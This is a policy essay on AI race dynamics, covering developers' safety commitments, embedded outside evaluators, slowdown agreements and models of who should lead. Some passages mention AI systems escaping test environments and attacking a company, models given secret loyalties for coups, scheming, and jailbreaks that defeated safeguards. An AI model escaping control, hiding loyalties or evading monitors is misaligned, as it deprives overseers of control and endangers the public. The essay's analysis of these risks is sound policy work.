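Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in their 2016 paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Any one of several people can do something that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for the world, and each judges independently whether the action would be good. Since some will overestimate its value, the person who acts is likely to be the most optimistic one, even if most of the others are right to hold back.

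If the action is in fact harmful, and each of n people has a chance e of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that somebody does it is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 10 percent with one person, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people who can each act alone give weight to the others' judgment, for example by talking to them or accepting a majority vote. Someone who is alone in favor of acting should also ask why nobody else is.

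Unlike the people in this model, AI developers watch one another, hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods, which makes their errors more alike. If five developers always made the same judgment, the chance of a harmful action would fall back to 10 percent, but none of them would object when they were all wrong. A developer also has a reason to reconsider building something if it knows that four well-informed rivals declined to build it, and why.

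But copying can also make the problem worse. A company that thinks a new training method is too dangerous may adopt it anyway once a rival has, because holding back no longer prevents its use. The company most optimistic about the risks then determines how soon the others adopt the method.

The curse is a good description of people who underestimate the danger, but many people at AI companies don't underestimate it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a thread about the two companies when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, which fits the curse. The symmetry objection fits his account of people at Anthropic, who he said understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they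 therefore had to build the technology themselves.

### What Coxon objected to

Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. When he left, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

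He also argued that joining the race in order to speed up alignment research requires extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and he thought one might be. He believed the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more practical, but he was less hopeful about preventing a global race.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

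Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, but his reply makes Anthropic's good intentions easier to believe, since a company that only wanted to look safe would hardly want its head of alignment science to write this. The reply is also evidence that those intentions matter less, because, as Grace argued, who is in charge makes little difference if nobody can solve alignment in time.

### How promises fail

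Even if the chosen group is the most careful today, it may not use its lead as promised. It could give in to commercial pressure or change its leaders. A government could seize its models, or a thief could steal them. Its staff could persuade themselves that the profitable choice is the safe one. If each of these five things has a 10 percent chance of happening before the lead matters, and they are independent, the group has about a 59 percent chance of keeping its promise.

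Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a safety commitment because of commercial pressure or because it honestly changed its mind. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4, the fourth level of its safety policy, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections before fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised. This is a fairly technical breach, and Anthropic had published the change in a marked-up document. Still, outsiders who rely on a promise about a future lead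 should expect that the company can revise it in the same way.

OpenAI faces a more serious accusation in a lawsuit that California filed in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also alleged that the cause was a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

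Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years studying technology executives' manifestos, applies the worry about money to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, noting that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that the proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the rules than let the industry design its own.

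Amodei had partly anticipated this. In the essay Karpf criticized, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. He also called on governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. So Karpf overstates when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation covering testing, evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Whether those rules would burden Anthropic depends on the details, and rules that kept companies in their current positions would benefit whichever one is ahead.

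New leaders may not feel bound by their predecessors' promises. OpenAI dropped its pledge to stop competing with a careful project, even though Altman was a leader of the company both then and when it made the pledge. A successor would have had less reason to keep it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its mission under any chief executive. The trust can request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR later reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

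Theft and seizure are worse than an ordinary broken promise. A government that takes over a leading project in an emergency gets the lead without having promised how to use that lead. A thief gets a model it could not yet have built, but not the original developer's caution. The simple inequality at the start relies on the assumption that a broken promise leaves the world no worse off than a rival's lead would, and that assumption fails here. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the unauthorized access to Mythos in April suggested Anthropic's security was not good enough for such dangerous capabilities.

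Motivated reasoning is the hardest failure to detect, because the people doing it may be sincere. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold.

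METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled, which put Anthropic at about that line. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed it. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

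Anthropic may have been right in August. Its report covered events only up to mid-July, while METR was estimating the speed in October, and the lower part of METR's range was well below the threshold. But the judgment was close, and the people making it worked for a company about to sell its shares. Anyone who holds shares in a leading developer has a financial interest in concluding that it can safely continue.

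### When the AI obeys and the group is the problem

A lead can be dangerous even if alignment succeeds completely, because alignment protects nobody from the developers themselves.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. Like Amodei, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The report describes three ways in which a very small group, or one person, could then take power, even in an established democracy:

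- A political or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The heads of an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that far exceeds human ability in planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

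A group with a long lead has, almost by definition, exclusive access to the most advanced AI. Suppose a careful group's lead lowers the chance of an AI accident by 5 percentage points but raises the chance that a few people take permanent control by 3 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the net benefit is only 2 points, which has to be weighed against the danger of speeding up the field.

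Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A developer can stay ahead in building AI without being the only one able to use its best model. It could let legislators, courts and several government agencies use the model while keeping it on its own computers. Sharing is harder to reconcile with caution about releases. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, also keeps an unusual power for itself and the partners it selects. Greater caution about misuse by strangers therefore requires everyone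 else to put more trust in the company.

### The case for choosing anyway

Supporters of a chosen group can answer that somebody will lead whether or not anyone chooses who, and that developers differ in ways outsiders can observe. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the documentation for v3.2, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025. DeepSeek may have tested the model without reporting it. But anyone could download the model, so the company could not have withdrawn it if it had proved dangerous.

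Outsiders can judge a company by other developers' tests of its models, as well as by what it chooses to disclose about itself. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, which gives results from an exercise where each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The tests covered behavior such as scheming, inventing facts and giving in to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. Such tests let people compare two developers' models directly.

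Companies also make different decisions in similar situations. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had roughly similar hacking abilities, and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The British AI Security Institute had found, after six hours of expert work, a jailbreak that defeated those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version. Anthropic looks more cautious here, though Hashim points out that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing the same.

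Evidence about testing can distinguish a developer that tests from one that apparently doesn't, which fairly answers anyone who thinks the symmetry objection makes all developers equal. It is much less useful for choosing between two companies that both test, and it doesn't show how many percentage points of catastrophic risk separate them.

Refusing to choose has a different effect from backing a group, which may also speed up the field. Someone who backs nobody can still try to make whichever company leads behave better. Hashim concluded that DeepSeek's apparent negligence strengthened the arguments for American companies to race, for chip controls and for international agreements on safety.

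### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

The main proposal for replacing trust with evidence is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

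Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

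The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, is much stronger. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

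OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table compares those agreements with Anthropic's arrangements, using details from Reuters, Tom's Guide and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
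| Anthropic: SecureBio | Review the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Test models and check that they behave as intended | More limited access than METR; paid by Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
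| OpenAI: METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run; a wider study of monitoring is not yet settled |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

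OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz adds that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though he still thinks the investigations are valuable and the evaluators well chosen.

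OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators may ask to speak to employees whom it hasn't approved in advance. But employees may be reluctant to speak freely, because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

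Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require them. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees to eventually apply for jobs at the company, and he compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. The objection about payment applies more to Faculty than to METR. METR accepts no money for evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, but independent funding doesn't stop its staff from wanting jobs at Anthropic.

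Outside reviewers find problems that companies miss. In March, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at OpenAI revealed more in October. Reviews can also change what a company publishes. After examining part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

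Redactions made METR's November study of Anthropic's speed harder to check, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted. He argued that the missing evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI would defeat the purpose of the study. He also said the study was separate from the new program, so its redactions don't show how Anthropic will treat its embedded evaluators. A government inspector could read such evidence without publishing it, but would have to keep it secure. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

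For now, a company can choose its evaluators and decide how long they stay. Amodei wants legislation to require evaluators, which would answer part of Karpf's objection. Even then, an evaluator who found that a leading company no longer meant to slow down could only report it, and somebody else would need the power to make the company stop.

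## Can one hold that view and also believe that slowing down is robustly good?

A company that decides when to stop may decide badly, so people who fear AI could try to slow every company down instead of backing one. Some people who back a chosen group refuse even to consider this. In the comments under Grace's essay, two readers argued about what such people must believe.

### The thread under Grace's essay

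Grace published her essay and posted it on the forum LessWrong on December 22, 2022. A reader called TW123 objected to her contrast between robustly good actions and plans that are terrible if one detailed model is wrong. His side of the exchange is on the page *All of TW123's Comments + Replies*. He took the danger seriously. Writing elsewhere as ThomasW, he says he worked full time at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, from its beginning, and he agrees that more time would be good, all else equal.

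He first pointed out that the same contrast could favor racing. He wrote that many people close to the US government would regard "being ahead of China in every technology" as robustly good, and nobody around them would question it. To them, the idea that AI might wipe out humanity is the highly specific model, and slowing down would be terrible if that model were wrong. Grace's argument therefore seemed entirely subjective to him.

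Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, answered that officials everywhere want more power for their own country, but people in other countries don't agree that this would be good. He didn't think anyone should call it robustly good "for any country, be it Saudi Arabia, France, or South Korea". He also knew of no coherent view on which slowing dangerous technology is usually bad, since humanity can't uninvent things. He borrowed Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it.

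A third reader thought the dispute was really about the word "dangerous". Almost everyone would slow down a technology they knew was dangerous, but the belief that AI is dangerous is itself a detailed model that might be wrong.

TW123 then compared two arguments. In the first, AGI is a dangerous technology, slowing dangerous technologies is robustly good, and people should do so even if somebody offers a complicated reason not to. In the second, some country is dangerous, being ahead of it in every technology is robustly good, and people should likewise ignore complicated reasons against that. Which argument looks obvious depends on one's starting assumptions. He worried that if officials took Grace's advice and stuck to what seemed robustly good, they would push AI forward.

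He later withdrew this comment, writing that it claimed too much because it made any way of reasoning suspect if people with false beliefs could use it to do harm. He was right to withdraw it, since by that standard arithmetic would be suspect because people who start with wrong figures get wrong totals. But his observation about the officials still holds. Calling something robustly good doesn't settle an argument between people who disagree about which assumptions are plausible.

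TW123 clarified that he had meant Grace's argument would appeal mainly to people who already agreed with it. Pace found this strange, because Grace had clearly written for people who worry about extinction from AI, many of whom had dismissed slowing down. TW123 replied that people who already thought slowing down was robustly good would hardly need an essay telling them to think about it. He thought the best audience was people who held another view, for example that the robustly good thing was for "their chosen group to be ahead" so that it could carry out a strategy they thought only it could carry out correctly. The people he had met who didn't want to think about slowing down did not seem to believe it would be robustly good, "because that just wouldn't be a consistent view". They seemed to think either that nothing is robustly good or that something else is, such as getting more power.

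His description is a little stronger than the leadership view, because it includes the belief that nobody else could carry out the strategy.

Pace said he now disagreed less, but that people sometimes "need help noticing the implications of their beliefs" because they have motives for not noticing. He thought the essay had helped some people notice, and had helped him a bit too. TW123 agreed with all of this.

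Pace's reply matters because TW123 had inferred what people believe from what they refuse to discuss. People can believe that a slowdown would be good but not have realized that they could do something about it, or think that they have no way to bring it about. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) calls the situation "a lose-lose" and finds no mechanism for slowing down except government. It also praises companies that release open-weight models, and describes as dark a future in which two powerful companies are the gatekeepers to AI. So someone can want a slowdown, see no way for companies to arrange one, and also reject the leadership view.

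### Where the contradiction lies

Nobody can consistently believe both that slowing AI down is better than speeding it up under nearly all plausible assumptions and that speeding it up is better under nearly all of them. If each claim were true under at least 90 percent of the plausible assumptions, both would be true together under at least 80 percent. But slowing down can't be both better and worse than speeding up under the same assumption. The same reasoning works whenever "nearly all" means more than half.

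The argument applies only if both claims compare the same two actions under the same set of plausible assumptions and the same values. It doesn't apply to TW123's officials, because their assumptions differ from Grace's, but people who accept her account of the danger can't avoid the argument for that reason.

One can hold both, because the leadership view compares outcomes, while the belief that slowing down is robustly good is about an action. On the leadership view, an outcome in which the chosen group is ahead is better than one in which a rival is ahead. The table uses invented chances of catastrophe to show how both can be true.

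| | AI moves fast | AI slows down |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen group leads | 20% | 16% |
| A rival leads | 30% | 26% |

The risk is 10 points lower if the chosen group leads, whatever the speed, and 4 points lower if AI slows down, whoever leads. Someone who believes both things would most like the chosen group to lead a slow field and would least like a rival to lead a fast one.

The two beliefs conflict only when the choice is between a fast field led by the chosen group and a slow field led by a rival. In the table, the risk is 20 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second, so keeping the lead is better. If slowing down cut the risk by 12 points instead of 4, the slow field would be safer, at 18 percent. The choice depends on which effect is larger, and the beliefs don't settle that because they are only about the direction of each effect.

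In practice a slowdown changes the group's chance of leading instead of deciding the matter outright. Let g be the danger that the slowdown removes and Δ the amount by which it lowers the group's chance of leading. As before, r − q is how much more dangerous the world is if the rival leads. The slowdown reduces the total risk only if

g > Δ(r − q).

This is the earlier inequality for racing turned around. It leaves room for both beliefs whenever Δ is zero or negative.

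### Three kinds of slowdown

In a general slowdown, Δ is zero, so any reduction in danger is enough to lower the risk. A slowdown by the chosen group alone makes Δ positive. It also removes less danger, because the group's extra care helps only if the group still gets there first or its rivals adopt what it learns. A slowdown by its rivals alone makes Δ negative, so it can lower the risk even if nobody becomes more careful.

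The next table gives an example with two people. One puts the danger from the rival at 30 percent and from the chosen group at 20 percent. The other puts both at 25 percent. The chosen group starts with a 60 percent chance of leading. A developer makes its own system 4 percentage points safer if it slows down willingly, but no safer if others hold it back.

| Slowdown | Group's chance of leading | Total risk if the rival is more dangerous | Total risk if both are equally dangerous |
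|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| General | 60% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| One-sided, by the chosen group | 30% | 25.8% | 23.8% |
| Rivals-only | 80% | 22.0% | 25.0% |

Both people want the general slowdown. They disagree about the one-sided slowdown, which one thinks raises the risk by 1.8 points and the other thinks lowers it by 1.2. The rivals-only slowdown appeals only to the person who trusts the chosen group more, while the other thinks it just changes who is likely to cause the disaster.

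Someone who holds the leadership view can welcome both a general slowdown and one that applies only to rivals, and can honestly say that slowing AI down would be good. Amodei takes roughly this position, since he asks American companies to slow down together and also supports chip controls on China.

A general slowdown may even appeal to such a person, because it also lengthens the leader's lead in time. If a rival is six months behind and everyone then works at half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the rival needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current level.

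Someone who holds the leadership view can sometimes support a one-sided slowdown too. In the example, the group's chance of leading fell by half. If that chance had stayed above about 43 percent, the slowdown would have lowered the total risk even on the assumption that the rival is much more dangerous. A leader that pauses for less time than its lead may keep most of its chance of winning, which is why people who want a lead for the sake of safety talk about using it to slow down.

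Rivals might also respond in ways that keep Δ small. A country that no longer fears losing may relax, and one that copies the leader's models has less to copy when the leader slows down. One online commenter suggests imagining that China had credibly paused on its own, asking how good that would be and why, and checking how many of those reasons would apply to an American pause. An American who would use a Chinese pause to get further ahead should expect China to take similar advantage of an American one, while an American who would feel able to slow down has some reason to expect China to slow down too.

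Slowing only the rival can backfire if the rival cuts corners to catch up. In the example, if the chip controls made the rival's system 10 points more dangerous, they would do no good even by the estimates of someone who trusts the chosen group. People who start from Grace's position have another reason to doubt chip controls, which may also worsen the arms race between superpowers that she warns against.

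Grace also points out that if the United States would slow down but for the fear that China would barge ahead, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger. It could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would agree. Her reasoning depends on American reluctance being about which country is ahead rather than the benefits of moving fast. An official who wants faster AI for its own sake would also reject a slowdown by both countries.

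### "Lead now, slow later"

Someone who wants a group to lead can also act on the two beliefs at different times, by getting the group ahead now and slowing down near the end. In a discussion of Grace's essay, one commenter thought that influential employees already reasoned this way, even at the companies that put the most effort into safety. The commenter wrote that the staff, weighted by their power, were extremely keen to race at least until they were near the brink of catastrophe, or until governments took the risk seriously enough to coordinate a slowdown.

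The plan is consistent, because speeding up today and slowing down in two years are different choices. But anyone who adopts it has to give up the belief that slowing down is robustly good at any time, and believe instead that it will be good later.

Zach Stein-Perlman made two points in 2023 that support the plan. First, extra time is more useful shortly before dangerous systems are built, because researchers can then study systems much like them. Second, slowing only the leaders lets more developers catch up. If a leader is six months ahead of a group of three companies and stops for six months, four companies are then competing for the lead, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rivals have caught up takes no precautions.

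One reader of Grace's essay guessed that a year with fairly advanced AI might be ten times as useful to safety researchers as a year with the AI available at the time. The reader also expected governments and companies to be more willing to slow down after a clear demonstration of danger. But some research has to happen in order, because people take time to see that a theory is wrong and to think of a better one. A short time with better models at the end may not make up for missing years at the start. The reader had considered this objection, and replied that people usually abandon theories because evidence accumulates, not just because years pass.

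A simple calculation shows what the plan requires. Suppose that hurrying now brings dangerous AI forward by E months and gives the chosen group L extra months of lead. Let a month near the end be worth k early months, and let t be the chance that the group will really spend the extra lead on safety. The plan gains more than it loses only if

t × L × k > E.

Suppose that hurrying takes 12 early months from the world but adds three months to the group's lead, and that late months are worth ten times as much as early ones. For hurrying to break even, the group must be at least 40 percent likely to use the extra lead to slow down. If late months are worth only four times as much, the group must be certain to do so. If they are worth three times as much, or if they are worth ten times as much but the extra lead is only one month, hurrying is a net loss even if the group is certain to slow down.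 The likelihood that the group would slow down is hard to estimate because no frontier developer has yet chosen to stop training for more than a few weeks.

The plan also needs good timing. In its ideal form, which some people call a surgical pause, a leader two years ahead would stop just before building something dangerous and wait slightly less than two years. But it may not know how large its lead is or how close the danger is. If it believes it is six months ahead but is really four months ahead, it will fall to second place during a five-month pause. If it expects dangerous AI next year but has already built it, it doesn't pause at all.

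The right moment to slow down may never seem to arrive. One commenter on Grace's essay asked readers to imagine choosing whether to build an AI 1 percent better than the best so far. Most of the time the answer seems to be yes, because the new system makes prettier pictures or predicts proteins better, and it doesn't kill anyone. Nobody knows which step will be fatal, and most people will probably guess wrong. Even if 99 companies decide the next step is too dangerous, one that disagrees can still take it.

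Amodei's version avoids part of this problem, because he thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now. The incidents of 2026 support slowing down now, because agents that break out of a test environment and attack a company can teach researchers things that a 2023 chatbot could not. But even if a slowdown would have been wasted in 2023, it doesn't follow that speeding up was right, since companies could have done neither. And since Amodei thinks the time to slow down has come, he can no longer argue for waiting on the grounds that a slowdown would be more useful later.

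Grace thought that none of the arguments for moving fast at first were decisive. She also questioned the idea that a slowdown could gain only a year or two, which makes choosing the right year for it seem so important. She observed that when regulation or public distaste slows a technology, the delay often lasts much longer than that.

The argument also doesn't show by itself that anyone needs to be ahead. If time is worth more near the end, that is a reason to slow down then, and a general slowdown would give everyone the valuable months without anyone needing a lead. A lead is necessary only if the chosen group will have to slow down alone. The reader who valued late time so highly did not recommend racing, and preferred to describe the task as laying the groundwork for slowing down when extra time is most needed. People can prepare laws and ways of checking compliance without pushing any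 developer ahead.

### How slowing down can go wrong

The case for a general slowdown is slightly less secure than the invented numbers make it look. People who replied to Grace described several ways restraint could make things worse.

- **It can store up a sudden jump.** If developers stop making larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, the next large model may be a much bigger step than it would have been. People would then have less chance to learn from the stages in between.
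- **It can slow the wrong companies.** Rules for companies that say they are building AGI may bind those with safety teams, and miss those that say they are only building powerful tools.
- **It can redirect research.** One commenter weakly guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from larger models to better algorithms.
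- **It can stop the useful work and leave the dangerous work.** Many countries held back nuclear power stations, but did much less to hold back nuclear weapons. A slowdown in commercial AI could likewise leave military projects running.
- **It can advertise the technology.** Telling people that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone may attract money and talent to it.

Several of these are doubts about whether a slowdown would be general. A law that stops civilian laboratories but not military ones, or careful companies but not careless ones, is a one-sided slowdown. Suppose a law lowers the risk from every system by 2 percentage points but also lowers the careful company's chance of leading from 60 to 40 percent. If its rival's system is 10 points riskier, the rival's greater chance of leading adds 2 points of risk and cancels the benefit. Someone who holds the leadership view could therefore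 oppose that law without opposing a general slowdown.

The danger of a sudden jump is different, because it applies even if everyone slows down equally. It makes g itself smaller, and possibly negative. How serious it is depends on what slows down. A slowdown that covers chips and algorithms as well as large training runs builds up much less potential for a jump, but it is harder to arrange.

Grace answered the related worry that ignorant regulators would pass the wrong rules. She argued that regulators don't need to understand a broad field if the aim is only to slow it down, because badly designed rules slow things down all the time. This is a fair point, but rules that slow a field by accident are also the most likely to slow some of its members more than others.

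### Is either view robust?

Neither view looks robust when applied to an actual group or policy. "It is better for the most careful developer to lead" is almost true by definition. "It is better for Anthropic to lead" or "for the United States to lead" depends on r being greater than q, which the group's supporters believe and its rivals deny. Racing to put that group ahead also requires the gain to exceed the danger that racing adds. Since nobody can measure the rival's risk or the added danger to within a few percentage points, an estimate could easily be wrong about whether racing helps or harms.

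The claim that slowing down is robustly good holds up better if the slowdown applies to all developers and the danger is real. Slowing down becomes harmful if it leads to a large, sudden jump in AI capabilities later or slows careful developers the most, but a well-designed policy can reduce both problems. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny would also consider it harmful, because they would lose useful technology and get almost nothing in return.

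Even people who accept the danger can start from a different prior. A later reviewer of Grace's essay argued that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, and that this should create a huge prior against stopping almost any technology. Grace's prior is about dangerous technologies, while the reviewer's is about technologies in general. AI belongs to both groups, so people can't settle the question by appealing to what usually works until they agree on which group to compare it with.

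But Pace's objection to TW123 reveals a difference between the two views. Governments that each act on the belief that they should be ahead can't all succeed, and they make one another's task harder, whereas governments that all act on the belief that dangerous technologies should move more slowly make one another's task easier. People who don't know whose judgment to trust therefore have a reason to prefer the general slowdown.

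ThomasW thought it would be good, whatever the strategic situation, for developers to adopt the habits of organizations that handle hazards well. This might be more robustly good than either slowing down or having a chosen group lead. Such organizations think carefully about failures that have not happened yet, distrust simple explanations of accidents, and watch their systems for unexpected behavior. Better habits would make both the chosen group and its rivals less dangerous without changing who leads, so someone with either view could support them. He added that they would not solve everything, and if they took a developer much time, it would again have to ask whether its rivals were spending that time too.

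## What agreements to slow down could would-be leaders accept?

A developer has less reason to worry about what its rivals are doing if they have all agreed to slow down and can check on one another. Such an agreement is harder to reach when several parties want to be first, because a slowdown can change who is ahead even if it makes everyone safer.

### What each side would sign

The earlier calculation about China also works for a bargain. As before, a is the chance that people lose control of AI, p is the chance that the United States leads, and v is the value of a rival's lead when one's own counts as 1. Suppose a deal changes a to a′ and p to p′. The United States gains from the deal only if

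(1 − a′) × [p′ + (1 − p′) × v] > (1 − a) × [p + (1 − p) × v].

China's condition is the same, with its own chances of leading, 1 − p and 1 − p′, in place of the American ones.

Suppose the United States has a 70 percent chance of leading without a deal, and a deal would cut the chance of losing control from 20 percent to 10. The table shows how likely an American lead would have to be under the deal for both countries to accept it.

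| How each country values the other's lead | American chance of leading that both accept |
|---|---|
| Nearly as good as its own (v = 0.9) | Any |
| Half as good as its own (v = 0.5) | 51% to 84% |
| As bad as losing control of AI (v = 0) | 62% to 73% |

The more the two countries care about being first, the less room they have for a deal. In the last two rows, the United States refuses terms that make the contest even, and China refuses terms that permanently keep the present order, which would give the United States a 100 percent chance of being first. In every row, both countries accept a general slowdown that leaves that chance at 70 percent.

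The range of deals both governments would accept also shrinks if they doubt the danger. If they think a deal would cut the risk only from 20 percent to 18, the range in the last row narrows to between 68 and 71 percent. If each side is too confident of winning, there may be no deal both would accept. Suppose v is 0, the United States puts its own chance at 70 percent, and China thinks the contest is even. The United States then insists on at least a 62 percent chance and China on at least 44 percent, which add up to more than 100.

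Each side must also believe that the other will keep its word. When Bessent says that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead, he is telling Beijing that v is zero for Washington, and a government that thinks so will be tempted to break an agreement as soon as doing so would secure the lead. Amodei argues that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Grace's safety-or-suicide game, a player has good enough reason to build if it thinks the chance that the other will build is above 20 percent.

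### A letter without terms

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, because society may need "the option to buy time".

The open letter did not require signatories to accept a slower pace, a limit or a change in anyone's position. Mowshowitz praises this drafting in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because people could sign if they wanted the option of slowing down but thought it too early to use it. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it.

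Support varied by company. Mowshowitz reproduces a count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. He found hardly any signatories from SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI. A pacing agreement would need all of these companies, so its prospects depend most on the least interested one.

In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate the framework, and third parties could verify their compliance. The signatories presented it as an addition to government action, which they expected to be too slow. The letter doesn't propose any terms, so we can't tell from it whether the companies would accept a particular slowdown.

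### Three steps and a waiting period

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
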